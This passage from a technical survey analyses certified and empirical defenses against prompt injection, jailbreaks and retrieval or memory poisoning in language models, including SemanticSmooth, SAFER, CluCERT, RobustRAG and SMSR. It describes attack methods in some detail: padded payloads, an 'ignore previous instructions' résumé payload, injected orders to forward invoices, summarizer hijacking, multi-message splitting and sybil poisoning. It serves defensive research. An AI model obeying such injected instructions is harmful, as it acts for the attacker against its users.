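An attacker can add extra words to an injection with almost no effort. Every inserted token counts toward a certificate's budget, whether it belongs to a greeting or to an order to forward invoices. To cover a seven-token command surrounded by 60 tokens of small talk, the certificate therefore needs a budget of at least 67 tokens.

Liu and colleagues tested whether length affects an attack's success by writing each injected instruction in versions of roughly 10, 20 and 60 tokens. Length made almost no difference for simple tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. Harder tasks such as grammar correction needed a longer instruction, and the attack generally worked well once the instruction exceeded about 20 tokens. The longer instructions contain explanations and examples, so the experiment does not measure the effect of padding with meaningless filler, but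 it shows that an attacker can use far more tokens than the certified budgets allow without weakening the attack.

The contest emails suggest that extra length does not reliably make a payload easier to notice, because ordinary work email is also long and often contains instructions. Abdelnabi and colleagues reran two versions of a commercial text classifier on 25,323 first-phase submissions that had made the assistant send an email. The classifiers detected 60% and 68% of them. On submissions from the second phase, which had stronger defenses, they detected 43% and 49%. A language model acting as judge detected 99.4% in the first phase and 96.5% in the second, but these measured rates are not guarantees.

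### Payloads short enough to certify

Some real injections fit within certified budgets. The ten web templates account for 11,306 injections, and about 55% of those follow templates with fewer than ten tokens, counting each blank as one token. Four of the five résumé payloads are also this short.

Spam filtering is the application best suited to a certificate. Liu and colleagues' threat model includes a spammer who adds an instruction to a message so that a language model labels it "non-spam". The original message is spam, and the defender wants it to be labelled as spam whatever the spammer adds, which is the kind of guarantee a standard certificate gives. On the Spam-assassin collection, CERT-ED's median certified radius was six words. For at least half the messages, adding up to six words cannot change the label, whatever the words are and wherever they appear. This covers an instruction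 as long as the five-word résumé payload that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions.

CERT-ED's base model was a small classifier that does not follow instructions. The same proof would apply to a language model that recognized spam equally well from a tenth of the words.

The résumé is a harder case. A seven-token payload requires a deletion rate of 90.6% at threshold 1/2, which leaves about 38 tokens of a 400-token résumé. The hiring manager's question depends on one line, and each token of that line has only a 9.4% chance of surviving. The model would probably answer "no" on most copies, even for a qualified applicant. The certificate would then prove that adding a short text cannot change the "no", but nearly every applicant would get that answer.

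Even in the spam case, the guarantee ends at the seventh word, and the spammer can write as many words as they like. The short web injections are weak evidence of how much an attacker would write against a certified defense. The people who wrote them faced no such defense, so they had no reason to write more, and their instructions seldom worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials with 13 models and found that models complied at most 8% of the time.

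A small certified budget is more meaningful when ordinary software limits how much the attacker can write. For example, an application can reject calendar titles or usernames above a fixed length. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest adding length and format limits to future benchmarks to represent attackers more realistically. If the attacker controls one field of at most six tokens, a deletion certificate for six insertions covers everything they can do there, though at threshold 1/2 it still requires deleting 89.1% of the text. The limit must also apply to the combined length of all the fields the attacker controls, since ten calendar entries with six-token titles can hold the whole 60-token payload.

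## Paraphrase-based smoothing and certification over meaning

An attacker can always write a payload longer than a certificate's token budget. Token counts also poorly measure an attack's effect, since a harmless rewording can change dozens of tokens while one added "not" can reverse a sentence. Some researchers have therefore replaced the noise in smoothing, which damages the text, with paraphrases that keep its meaning. They hope that attacks depend on their exact wording, so that paraphrasing disrupts them but preserves the user's request.

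### SemanticSmooth

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) keeps SmoothLLM's vote but replaces its typos with rewrites. Its method, SemanticSmooth, makes ten copies of a prompt and asks the language model itself to rewrite each one. The seven kinds of rewrite are correcting spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, swapping verbs and nouns for synonyms, translating into French, summarizing, paraphrasing, and reformatting as Markdown. The model samples its words at random, so repeating a rewrite gives a different text. The model then responds to every copy, and the vote decides whether to answer or refuse.

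A small neural network, the policy, chooses which rewrites to use for each prompt. Ji and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the model refused a rewritten jailbreak or correctly answered a rewritten benign prompt. The trained policy favored heavy rewrites for jailbreaks, such as summaries and Markdown, and spelling and tense changes for benign prompts, which leave them nearly as the user wrote them.

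The table shows the 2024 results on 50 harmful requests, without and with the defense. The attacker prepared each prompt against the undefended model. GCG and PAIR are the attacks used to test SmoothLLM, and AutoDAN refines handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. The last column gives the share of benign instructions that the model followed correctly.

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | Instructions followed |
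|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 100% → 2% | 100% → 20% | 100% → 26% | 46.8% → 44.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 92% → 0% | 86% → 24% | 76% → 0% | 44.7% → 31.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | not reported | 92% → 28% | 58% → 0% | 60.8% → 58.7% |

The policy accounts for much of the usefulness that Vicuna kept. Summarizing every copy gave almost the same protection, but Vicuna then followed only 29.1% of instructions. With SmoothLLM's character swaps, it followed 18.7%.

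Attacks aimed at the defended system succeeded more often. On Vicuna, SemanticSmooth reduced PAIR's success rate from 76% to 34% and AutoDAN's from 90% to 42%. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2025) later published a larger test under the same title, with 150 harmful requests and an attack that refines prompts by random search. The defense reduced that attack's success rate from 94.7% to 28.7% on Vicuna and from 85.3% to 5.3% on GPT-3.5.

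These models are now several generations old, and the figures are mainly of historical interest. SemanticSmooth also claims no certificate.

### What a proof would need

Every smoothing certificate depends on how similar the noisy copies of a clean text and an attacked text are. Suppose a rewriter turns the text $x$ into the copy $z$ with probability $T(z\mid x)$. The overlap between the rewrites of $x$ and those of an attacked text $x'$ is

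$$\omega(x,x')=\sum_z \min\{T(z\mid x),\,T(z\mid x')\}.$$

The overlap is 1 if the two texts produce the same copies equally often, and 0 if they never produce the same copy. The base model treats identical copies identically, so its average score can differ between the two texts by at most $1-\omega(x,x')$. If $S(x)$ is the set of texts that the attacker may put in place of $x$, then

$$p_{adv}\ \ge\ p_A-\Big(1-\min_{x'\in S(x)}\omega(x,x')\Big).$$

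In the masking certificate, for example, $S(x)$ contains every text that differs from $x$ in at most $d$ tokens, and the smallest overlap is $\beta^d$, the probability that the masks cover all $d$ changes. Certifying over meaning would require defining $S(x)$ as the set of all texts that mean the same as $x$ and computing the smallest overlap across that set, but a language model used as a paraphraser provides neither the set nor the overlap.

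The first problem is defining the set of paraphrases. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains safety detectors to give the same score to every paraphrase of a text. It prompts one language model to rephrase each text and uses another to discard candidates that change the meaning. The resulting set is useful for testing, but an attacker can use a paraphrase that is not in it, so consistent scores on the set do not support a claim about every paraphrase.

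Bounding the overlap is no easier. With an open-weight model, a defender can calculate how likely the model is to produce a given copy from each of two texts, and can estimate the overlap between the two output distributions by sampling. But the certificate depends on the smallest overlap over all of $S(x)$, including texts that nobody has written yet. The rewriter is a neural network whose output may change sharply after a small change in wording, so bounding the overlap would require a proof that the rewriter is robust, which is the same kind of proof the defender wanted for the assistant.

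Small differences also compound over a long text. Even if one could prove that the rewriter's probabilities for each token overlapped by 99% between the two inputs, the guaranteed overlap for a 400-token rewrite would be only $0.99^{400}$, or about 2%.

A defender can still combine a certificate with a language model by applying the random noise first. Self-denoised smoothing masks random words and then has a language model fill the gaps. If the masks hide everything the attacker changed, the language model receives the same masked text as it would without an attack, so the masking proof still applies with the language model treated as part of the base model. Filling the gaps may raise the clean score, but the certificate is still measured in changed words. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* calls its random masking "Certified Semantic Smoothing",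 which may mislead readers because "semantic" there refers to the tokens that carry the user's request.

### Synonym lists

A method can meet both requirements if it reduces "the same meaning" to a table of interchangeable words. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) lets the attacker replace any or all of the words in a text, each only with a synonym from a fixed table. The table comes from word vectors, lists of numbers that are close together for words with similar uses. Two words count as synonyms if the cosine similarity of their vectors is at least 0.8.

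The noise replaces each word $x_i$ with a random member of a larger set of related words, $P_{x_i}$. To build this set, Ye and colleagues follow chains of synonyms outward from the word and keep up to $K$ of the words they reach, choosing those closest to the original. The worst overlap for the word is then a matter of counting:

$$q_{x_i}=\min_{x_i'\in S_{x_i}}\frac{|P_{x_i}\cap P_{x_i'}|}{|P_{x_i}|},$$

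where $S_{x_i}$ is the word's entry in the synonym table. The theorem requires the sets of a word and its synonyms to be equally large. Because the noise treats each word independently, the overlap for a whole text is at least the product of the $q_{x_i}$, and an attack can shift any label's score by at most $1-\prod_i q_{x_i}$. The verdict is certified if its lead over the runner-up is more than twice this amount.

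Suppose ten words in a review have an overlap of 0.98 and the rest an overlap of 1. The product is about 0.82, so with two labels the certificate holds if the clean score is above 0.68. With 50 such words, the product falls to 0.36, and even a perfect clean score would not be enough. Long texts can therefore be certified only if nearly all their words have complete overlap.

Many words do. If a chain of synonyms leads to fewer than $K$ words in total, every word in the group gets the whole group as its set. The noise then erases all trace of which member the attacker chose, and the substitution cannot affect the result. A larger $K$ makes this more common, but it also lets the noise replace words with more distant relatives. Ye and colleagues measured the effect on film reviews with a small convolutional network:

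| Largest set size $K$ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

With BERT, a larger pretrained language model, certified accuracy on the film reviews reached 87.35%. An unprotected BERT classifier was 91% accurate on clean reviews and 20.1% under one synonym attack. On Amazon reviews, the convolutional network's certified accuracy was only 24.92%, up from 14.00% for the best earlier method.

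SAFER's film result lets the attacker change every word of the review, but only by swapping in words from its table. CERT-ED has a median radius of just two words on the same collection, though the two results aren't directly comparable because CERT-ED allows any replacement, as well as insertions and deletions. Ye and colleagues leave attacks with words outside the table to future work.

### CluCERT and its radii

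*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) extends synonym noise to a chat model. A language model first ranks the words in a text by importance, and only the top ones are kept. The method then replaces random words with synonyms, mostly from the dictionary database WordNet, and groups the copies by the similarity of their sentence vectors. It keeps only the largest group, on the theory that copies outside it have drifted in meaning, and takes a vote over the chat model's answers to the remaining copies.

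Wang and colleagues tested 2,000 examples from each of three collections with GPT-3.5, using 1,000 copies per example. CluCERT's average radius was 1.58 words for film-review sentences, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for school math problems. RanMASK, the earlier masking method, averaged 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. CluCERT was about 6.8 times as fast as self-denoised smoothing, because looking up a synonym takes much less computation than filling a gap with a language model.

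Although the noise consists of synonyms, the stated guarantee covers any replacement of up to $d$ words. If the text has $n$ words and each copy keeps $s$ of them unchanged, the bound on the change in any label's score is

$$\gamma\left(1-\binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the greatest probability that the verdict changes when at least one of the attacker's words stays visible. With $\gamma=1$, this is the usual masking bound.

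The published radii are probably too large to be proven guarantees. The derivation assumes that once the attacker's words are masked, the clean and attacked texts produce the same copy. But CluCERT replaces the masked words with their synonyms, so the copy still depends on them. If an attacker changes "flights" to "pizza", the copy will contain a synonym of "pizza". The factor $\gamma$ should also be a worst case, but Wang and colleagues approximate it with the clean score, explicitly assuming independence.

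Discarding copies causes another difficulty. The paper proves that a larger lead after clustering gives a larger radius in the formula, but it does not limit how much the attacked text's largest group could differ from the clean text's. The radii also apply to the shortened text, and changing one word in the original might alter the importance ranking and so change several of the surviving words.

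Even choosing the synonyms involves judgment. In the paper's opening example, an airline's response to delayed flights changes from "thoughtful" to "polite", and the model's classification of the sentence changes from positive to mixed. Wang and colleagues treat this as an error caused by a trivial substitution, but many readers would find "polite" fainter praise.

Synonym certificates have a more basic problem for the mail assistant, because no series of synonym swaps turns the clean 400-token email into the 460-token email with the payload. A certificate at the clean email therefore does not cover the attack. A certificate at the attacked email would only stop someone from reusing a known payload with synonyms swapped in, and would not cover the same instruction with its clauses rearranged.

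### Attacks that consist of meaning

Suppose someone solved both technical problems and built a rewriter that maps all texts with the same meaning to the same distribution of copies and never loses or adds anything. It would be an excellent defense against optimized gibberish but useless against a semantic injection, a fluent payload that works through its meaning. Every rewrite of the attacked email would contain the order to forward the invoices, and no rewrite of the clean email would. The overlap between the two distributions would be zero, so the guaranteed score would be $p_A-1$, which is never above zero.

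A less faithful rewriter gives a larger overlap if it sometimes drops the payload, and a summary might well drop 60 tokens out of 460. But the certificate has to hold for every payload the attacker could write, including one written to look like the main point of the message. A rewriter that reliably removed such a payload and kept the sender's real requests would already be separating the attacker's instructions from legitimate content, a task with theoretical limits of its own.

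The SemanticSmooth experiments provide evidence that paraphrasing preserves even attacks that look meaningless. Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 successful GCG prompts. The gibberish suffix disappeared in only 17 cases. In the other 83 it became a readable instruction, most often to use a particular output format (25 cases) or to present the answer as code (23). Human evaluators who saw a model's answer to one GCG prompt, along with paraphrases of that prompt and another, picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. Rewording also preserved fluent attacks. One PAIR prompt used a story to ask how to commit mail fraud, and its summary kept both the story and the demand that the answer begin with "Sure".

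Yet paraphrasing cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 100% to 12%. The most likely explanation is that a model can easily recognize a plainly stated harmful request, and its safety training leads it to refuse. Paraphrasing can therefore help against jailbreaks even when it preserves everything the attacker asked for. It doesn't help in this way against an injected order to forward some invoices, because models are not trained to refuse ordinary office tasks.

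Rewriting could also weaken an injection by turning a command into a report. "Forward the invoices to this address" might become "The sender asks for the invoices to be forwarded", which an assistant is perhaps less likely to obey. This precaution could be worthwhile but would need testing, and an attacker can word the payload so that a faithful summary still reads as an instruction.

The rewriter is also exposed to the attack if it is a language model, because it may obey the payload in the untrusted document it is asked to summarize. A program that looks up synonyms in a table cannot follow instructions. A summarizer without access to tools cannot forward the invoices itself, but an attacker can tell it to omit the rest of the email and output only the injected instruction, worded as strongly as possible. The assistant then receives that instruction as a trusted summary. The vote offers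 little protection because the same model writes all ten copies and is likely to make the same mistake in most of them. Attackers can also address the summarizer separately from the assistant, much as they did with the conditional payloads against MELON.

### The 2026 audit of semantic jailbreaks

Pratap and colleagues tested how defenses of this kind perform against fluent attacks. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. The prompts used devices such as role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios, and averaged about 400 tokens. The team ran them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters: Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4, Granite 4.1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6. Before inspecting the results, they wrote down the assumption behind each of six defenses and what its failure should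 look like. The audit produced 13,800 records, counting each run at each setting separately. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 classified the answers, and three people checked a subset.

With no defense, four of the six models refused all 100 single-message attacks. Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite with 56, so the average attack success rate across the six models was 13.33%. The table shows the success rates with each single-message defense.

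| Defense | Average, six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Highest of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 24% | 56% | 0% |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% | 1.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 38% | 49% | 4% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.2% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.7% | 36% | 28% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% | 11% | 52% | 5% |

Under semantic smoothing, 192 of 1,200 attacks (16.00%) succeeded, 2.67 percentage points more than with no defense. The votes on a given prompt tended to be all safe or all jailbroken, so adding more copies would change little. The team had predicted this agreement among votes for rewrites that preserve the attacker's intent.

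Each prompt had seven rewrites, and Pratap and colleagues point out that seven unanimous safe votes would have been enough to "certify" the result. At their confidence level, such a vote shows that more than 59% of all possible rewrites of the prompt are safe. The failures therefore did not come from having too few votes. This guarantee is weaker than a robustness certificate because it covers only the rewrites of one prompt and does not apply if the attacker changes that prompt.

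Character noise had the largest harmful effect. SmoothLLM raised Phi-4's rate from 24% to 38%, which the team reports as statistically significant ($p\approx0.03$), while Granite's rate fell from 56% to 49%, which was not significant ($p\approx0.32$). The team hypothesizes that typos leave a role-play understandable but disturb the surface features that trigger a refusal, so a model already close to complying now complies. They predict that more noise would widen the gap on such models, but did not test this.

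Erase-and-check had the same average success rate, 13.16%, whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% (198 tokens) of the prompt. In all 1,800 records, the erased versions of a prompt were either all safe or all unsafe, as the team had predicted.

Self-denoised smoothing had the lowest average rate, but only because Granite's rate halved; Phi-4's rose by 12 points. Pratap and colleagues argue that a model asked to fill the gaps in a role-play prompt naturally restores the role-play. The perplexity filter looks for improbable text, but its improbability score never triggered it in 3,000 runs because the prompts are ordinary English.

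The sixth defense monitors a whole conversation for signs of harmful intent. In the test, each harmful goal was split into four polite messages. These attacks succeeded in 42.1% of 6,000 conversations. The monitor flagged only 12.1% of the successful attacks, compared with 15.1% of the conversations in which no jailbreak occurred. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused all single-message attacks, complied in 75.7% of the four-message conversations.

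### How far the audit supports a conclusion about injection

The rise of 2.67 points is weak evidence that semantic smoothing does harm. Pratap and colleagues give no significance test for it, and the two-proportion test they use elsewhere gives $p\approx0.14$. Some of their other increases cannot be effects of the defense. Erase-and-check and the perplexity filter, as described, only block prompts, so they cannot make a model comply with something it would otherwise refuse. Yet DeepSeek's rate rose from 0% to 11% with erase-and-check, and Gemma's rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter. These changes must come from random variation between runs or from differences in how the team generated and judged the answers, either of which could equally explain the smaller changes under semantic smoothing. The data do support the weaker claim that rewriting gave no measurable protection.

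Ji and colleagues' results on handwritten jailbreaks suggest the opposite. In their 2025 test on Vicuna, SemanticSmooth cut the success rate of the DAN ("do anything now") family of jailbreaks from 42.7% to 10.0%. The two studies use different prompts, models and judges, and the learned policy may also have helped. Evidently, an attack can fail even when its meaning is preserved, at least when the model has been trained to refuse the request.

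The low starting rates also limit the audit, because a defense cannot improve on a model that already refuses everything. Nearly all the evidence about single-message attacks therefore comes from Phi-4 and Granite. The attacks were not adapted to the defenses. An attacker who knew about the rewriting step could select prompts that survive it, so the success rates probably understate what a determined attacker would achieve.

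All the attacks in the audit were jailbreaks, so applying its findings to prompt injection is an inference. Like the attacks that defeated the rewrites, a semantic injection works through its meaning rather than particular tokens. The four models that refused every single-message attack did so because the requests were harmful, and a payload asking for invoices would not trigger the same refusals. Injection might therefore be harder to stop by rewriting than these jailbreaks were. But an injected order, unlike a jailbreak, conflicts with the user's actual request, and a rewrite that turns the order into a description could make the model more likely to follow the user. Measuring this would require a test with payloads inside documents, including payloads written for the summarizer.

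## Isolating documents and aggregating the answers

Some certificates count documents instead of tokens, so a longer payload does not exceed their budget. The attacker can put any text of any length in the documents it controls, but it controls only $k'$ of the $k$ documents the model reads. This threat model suits retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system finds passages relevant to a question and a language model answers from them, as in AI search engines. An ordinary RAG system puts all the passages into one prompt, so a single malicious passage can control the answer.

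*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) introduces RobustRAG and describes it as the first defense with a certificate against retrieval corruption. The attacker knows the question, the model and the defense, and can place $k'$ malicious passages at any rank in the search results. These push out the $k'$ lowest-ranked honest passages, leaving the other $k-k'$ on the list.

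RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. A payload can corrupt only the answer from its own passage, because the model processes the other passages without it. The certificate guarantees that the combined answer stays correct, so it can start from clean passages and still cover a fluent injection of any length.

### A vote among ten passages

For a multiple-choice question, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and one is malicious. The honest passages produce nine votes, and the attacker can add one vote to any answer. The answer that leads among the honest votes is certain to win if it is ahead by more than one vote. In general, if $k'$ of the $k$ passages are malicious, that lead must be greater than $k'$.

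The table shows what this means when every honest passage votes for one of two answers.

| Malicious passages | Honest votes | Required lead | Closest safe split | Split the attacker can turn into a 5–5 tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | more than 1 | 6–3 | 5–4 |
| 2 | 8 | more than 2 | 6–2 | 5–3 |
| 3 | 7 | more than 3 | 6–1 | 5–2 |
| 5 | 5 | more than 5 | none | 5–0 |

With five malicious passages, even a unanimous honest vote guarantees nothing.

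Many retrieved passages don't contain the answer, and the model is told to reply "I don't know" to these. If three honest passages give the right answer and the rest abstain, the right answer leads by three, which is enough to withstand two malicious passages but not three. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the problem is solvable only when useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. Otherwise, even a person could not work out the right answer from the passages alone.

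A running system has all ten votes but cannot identify the malicious ones. The clean search results are still guaranteed to produce the same winner if its lead is greater than $2k'$, because each malicious passage may have added a vote for the winner and taken one from the runner-up. With one malicious passage, a 7–3 vote is enough, but a 6–4 vote is not.

### Combining answers in free text

A simple vote does not work for free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different answers. RobustRAG addresses this in two ways.

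The keyword method extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It drops the rare keywords and asks the model to answer the question using the rest, without showing it any passages. In the short-answer experiments, a keyword had to appear in at least 20% of the answers that were not "I don't know", or in three answers if that was fewer. If all ten passages produce answers, the threshold is two. A single malicious passage that names Mount Fuji as the highest mountain adds "Fuji" only once, so the word is left out of the final prompt.

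The decoding method combines the answers as the model writes. At each step, the model calculates next-token probabilities from each passage separately, and RobustRAG adds up each token's probabilities across passages. A passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, whatever the passage contains. If the top token's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than a threshold $\eta$, RobustRAG writes the top token. Otherwise, it writes the token the model would choose without any passages.

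Free text also needs a different definition of robustness, since an answer can change its wording and remain good. Let $M(r,a)$ score a response $r$ against a reference answer $a$, and let $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{P},k')$ be the set of all search results the attacker can produce from the clean results $\mathcal{P}$. The defense $F$ is $\tau$-robust on a question $q$ if

$$M\big(F(q,\mathcal{P}'),a\big)\ \ge\ \tau\quad\text{for every }\mathcal{P}'\in\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{P},k').$$

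For a question with one right answer, $\tau$ is 1 if the response is guaranteed to be correct and 0 otherwise. Certified accuracy is the average of $\tau$ over a test set.

The set $\mathcal{A}$ is infinite, but the attacker's text can affect the result only through the counts or the probabilities. The proof for the keyword method sorts the honest keywords by count. With a threshold of two and one malicious passage, keywords with a count of two or more always stay, and the attacker controls whether each keyword with a count of one stays. The certification procedure runs the model on every combination of keywords the attacker could leave in and takes the lowest score. If the attacker controls more than about 15 keywords, there are too many combinations to test, and the procedure records a score of zero.

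For the decoding method, the procedure calculates the leading token's advantage among the honest passages at each step. If the advantage exceeds $\eta+k'$, the attacker cannot change the token. If it is smaller, the only possible tokens may be the leading token and the one the model would write without passages, in which case the procedure follows both. If the attacker could force some other token, the score is zero.

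The keyword procedure, as printed in the paper, misses one case. If only four honest passages produce an answer and the malicious passage adds a fifth, the threshold falls to 20% of five, which is one. The attacker's keyword then reaches the final prompt, but the procedure checks only keywords from honest answers. The correct certificate in this case is zero. If the experiments followed the printed version exactly, some of the certified figures for the keyword method are too high.

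### What RobustRAG certified

Xiang and colleagues took 100 questions each from RealtimeQA, which covers recent news, and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They also had the models write 50 short biographies, which another language model scored from 0 to 100. They used Google Search to retrieve ten passages for each question and biography. The certificates cover one malicious passage.

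On RealtimeQA with Mistral-7B, the keyword method was 71% accurate without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 38%. Ordinary retrieval was 69% accurate without an attack and had no certified accuracy. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, where a plain vote is possible, accuracy was 81% without an attack and certified accuracy was 71%. Much of the certified accuracy is therefore lost in combining free-text answers.

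The team also ran real attacks. Injected instructions succeeded against ordinary retrieval with Llama 2 on 97% of the questions in RealtimeQA and 93% of those in Natural Questions. The keyword method cut these rates to 12% and 10%, and the decoding method cut them to 5% and 6%. With Mistral-7B and the keyword method, RealtimeQA accuracy under this attack was 72%. The worst-case accuracy for those questions therefore lies between the certified 38% and the measured 72%.

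The certified figures look less impressive when compared with a model that answers without reading any passages. An attacker cannot influence that model through the search results, so its ordinary score is also its certified score. The ranges in the table cover the keyword and decoding methods.

| Model and task | No passages | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | 8% | 62–71% | 37–38% |
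| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 30% | 61–62% | 26–29% |
| Mistral-7B, biographies | 59.4 | 63.4–71.2 | 45.6–51.2 |
| Llama 2, RealtimeQA | 2% | 61–64% | 31–34% |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 10% | 53–56% | 31–36% |
| Llama 2, biographies | 19.6 | 62.2–70.6 | 38.8–46.4 |

On two of the three tasks, Mistral-7B has a better guarantee without passages than with RobustRAG, although RobustRAG scores higher when there is no attack. The certificate adds most for recent news, which the model could not have learned in training. Current models can answer far more questions without passages than the two tested here, so the certificate probably now helps mainly with recent or private information. The lowest biography figure for each model is an estimate rather than a guarantee, because the team scored only a sample of the possible responses.

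RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval, much less than randomized smoothing, which processes thousands of copies of each input. On RealtimeQA, the decoding method lost seven points of clean accuracy with one passage per group, but none with three. However, ten passages then form only four groups, so one malicious passage corrupts a quarter of the answers, which lowered the certified accuracy.

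### Filtering out the passages that disagree

Later methods compare the passages, discard the outliers and let the model read the rest in full, which keeps details that a vote would lose. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer from each passage separately, uses a second model to find contradictions between the answers, and keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked passages. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 80.1 on biographies, compared with 81 for ordinary retrieval and 61.2 for RobustRAG. With an injection in the top-ranked passage, it scored 77.9.

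The proof for this method depends on how often the contradiction detector makes mistakes, and it applies only when at most a fifth of the passages are malicious and the number of passages is large. With ten passages, two of them malicious, the proof requires the detector to wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers less than 6.25% of the time. The detector Shen and colleagues used was about 91% accurate on a standard test. That is a different measure, but it gives little confidence that the detector meets the condition. An attacker could also write a passage that gives the right answer and includes a link to a malicious site. The link contradicts nothing, so the passage may pass the filter and reach the model.

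*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares passages by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. In the standard setup, the system retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 groups of three. It finds the group at the center of the tightest cluster containing more than half of the groups, and passes a weighted average of that group's embeddings to the model. The certificate requires more than half of the groups to be free of poisoned passages. One poisoned passage leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, but two leave only 20, so the certificate covers only one poisoned passage.

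PRA-RAG's theorem limits the angle by which an attack can move the selected group's embedding, but it does not guarantee that the answer stays the same. Across the tests, the average limit under attack ranged from about 48 to 134 degrees. At 90 degrees, two embeddings have a cosine similarity of zero, so the certificate often allows a complete change of meaning. To show that the selected group is clean, Tan and colleagues assume that clean and poisoned groups are clearly separated in the embedding space.

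PRA-RAG's measured results are much better than its guarantee. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, it cut the success rate of a poisoning attack from 46% to 1%. But the method targets false facts, and Tan and colleagues say defending against prompt injection is not its main purpose.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that its filter removes every poisoned document if fewer than half of the documents are poisoned and each poisoned one is far enough from the clean ones in a separate model's internal representation. A defender cannot check this distance without already knowing which documents are poisoned. As with SmoothLLM, the guarantee depends on a property of the attack.

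### Poisoned agent memory

Some agents consult notes they saved in earlier sessions. An attacker who gets a false note into this memory can influence answers long afterward, including answers to other users. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) combines two defenses against this attack.

The server adds a cryptographic signature to every note saved through the normal process, and the agent ignores unsigned notes. This stops an attacker who writes directly to the database, provided the signing key stays secret. In Sharma's tests, it cut the success rate of such attacks from 93–100% to zero. It does not stop an ordinary user who persuades the agent to save a false note, because the server signs that note like any other.

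For signed notes, SMSR finds the 20 most relevant, draws five at random, and has the agent answer from those. It does this five times. A language model judges each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the most common verdict determines which answer the user gets. If one of the 20 notes is poisoned, each draw has a 25% chance of including it. The proof assumes that every draw containing a poisoned note produces a malicious answer and that the attacker needs three such draws. The probability of at least three is

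$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.25^{\,i}\,0.75^{\,5-i}\approx 10.4\%.$$

With two poisoned notes the bound is 40.2%, and with three it is 68.4%. In 450 trials with one poisoned note, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. Sharma also tested an attacker who only talks to the agent and leads it to write the false note itself. That attacker's success rate fell from 65.3% to 5.3%.

The bound applies to a single query. SMSR makes new draws for each query, so over ten queries the bound on the probability of at least one malicious answer rises to about 67%. The proof also requires a strict majority, but the algorithm picks the most common of three verdicts. For example, two malicious answers, two correct ones and one that is neither produce a tie. If ties went to the attacker, two contaminated draws could be enough, and the bound for one poisoned note would be 36.7%.

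The judge is a larger problem, because every test question in the experiments came with a known correct answer and a known malicious one, and a deployed system has neither. If a judge could reliably recognize malicious answers without these references, the system could discard the malicious answers and would not need the vote.

### Where agreement between documents is not available

All these methods rely on several benign documents independently supporting the same answer. This fails when the answer combines facts from different documents. If one page names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither page alone is enough to work out where the film's director was born. On HotpotQA, a set of such questions, Quan and colleagues measured RobustRAG's accuracy at 55–57% without an attack, compared with 71–76% for ordinary retrieval.

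Isolation can even help the attacker here. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026), a study of attacks spread over several documents, describes earlier work in which a single malicious document misled a model on such questions by presenting the whole chain of evidence. Under RobustRAG, the model would answer "I don't know" from each benign page but answer confidently from the malicious one. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting the question into simpler ones and certifying each. That could work if several pages support each step, but it also depends on splitting the question correctly, and a wrong answer at one step would affect the next.

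An attacker who publishes many pages can also exceed the budget. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) uses sets of six passages that support the same false answer in different words, so that a filter for near-duplicates does not remove them. Each set has six passages so that it can dominate the top ten results. If all six appear there, the attacker has a majority and no vote can certify the right answer.

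Search engines make this harder by ranking established sites higher, but the certificate takes the number of malicious pages as given. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) tries to keep poisoned documents out of the results. It splits each document into fragments, and its guarantee holds only if the attacker controls few of them, which rules out pages the attacker wrote entirely.

Agents have a further difficulty, because many legitimate actions follow from a single message. If a landlord emails to ask for a signed copy of the lease, no other email will repeat the request. If one message's vote is enough for the agent to send a document, an attacker can trigger the action with one email. If the agent requires two votes, it ignores the landlord, while the attacker only has to send a second email, which takes almost no effort. The same requirement may be a real obstacle to an attacker who has to get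 two pages into the top search results.

RobustRAG certifies only the combined answer, so the agent must hold back every tool call until the isolated runs have finished, as with SmoothLLM's vote.

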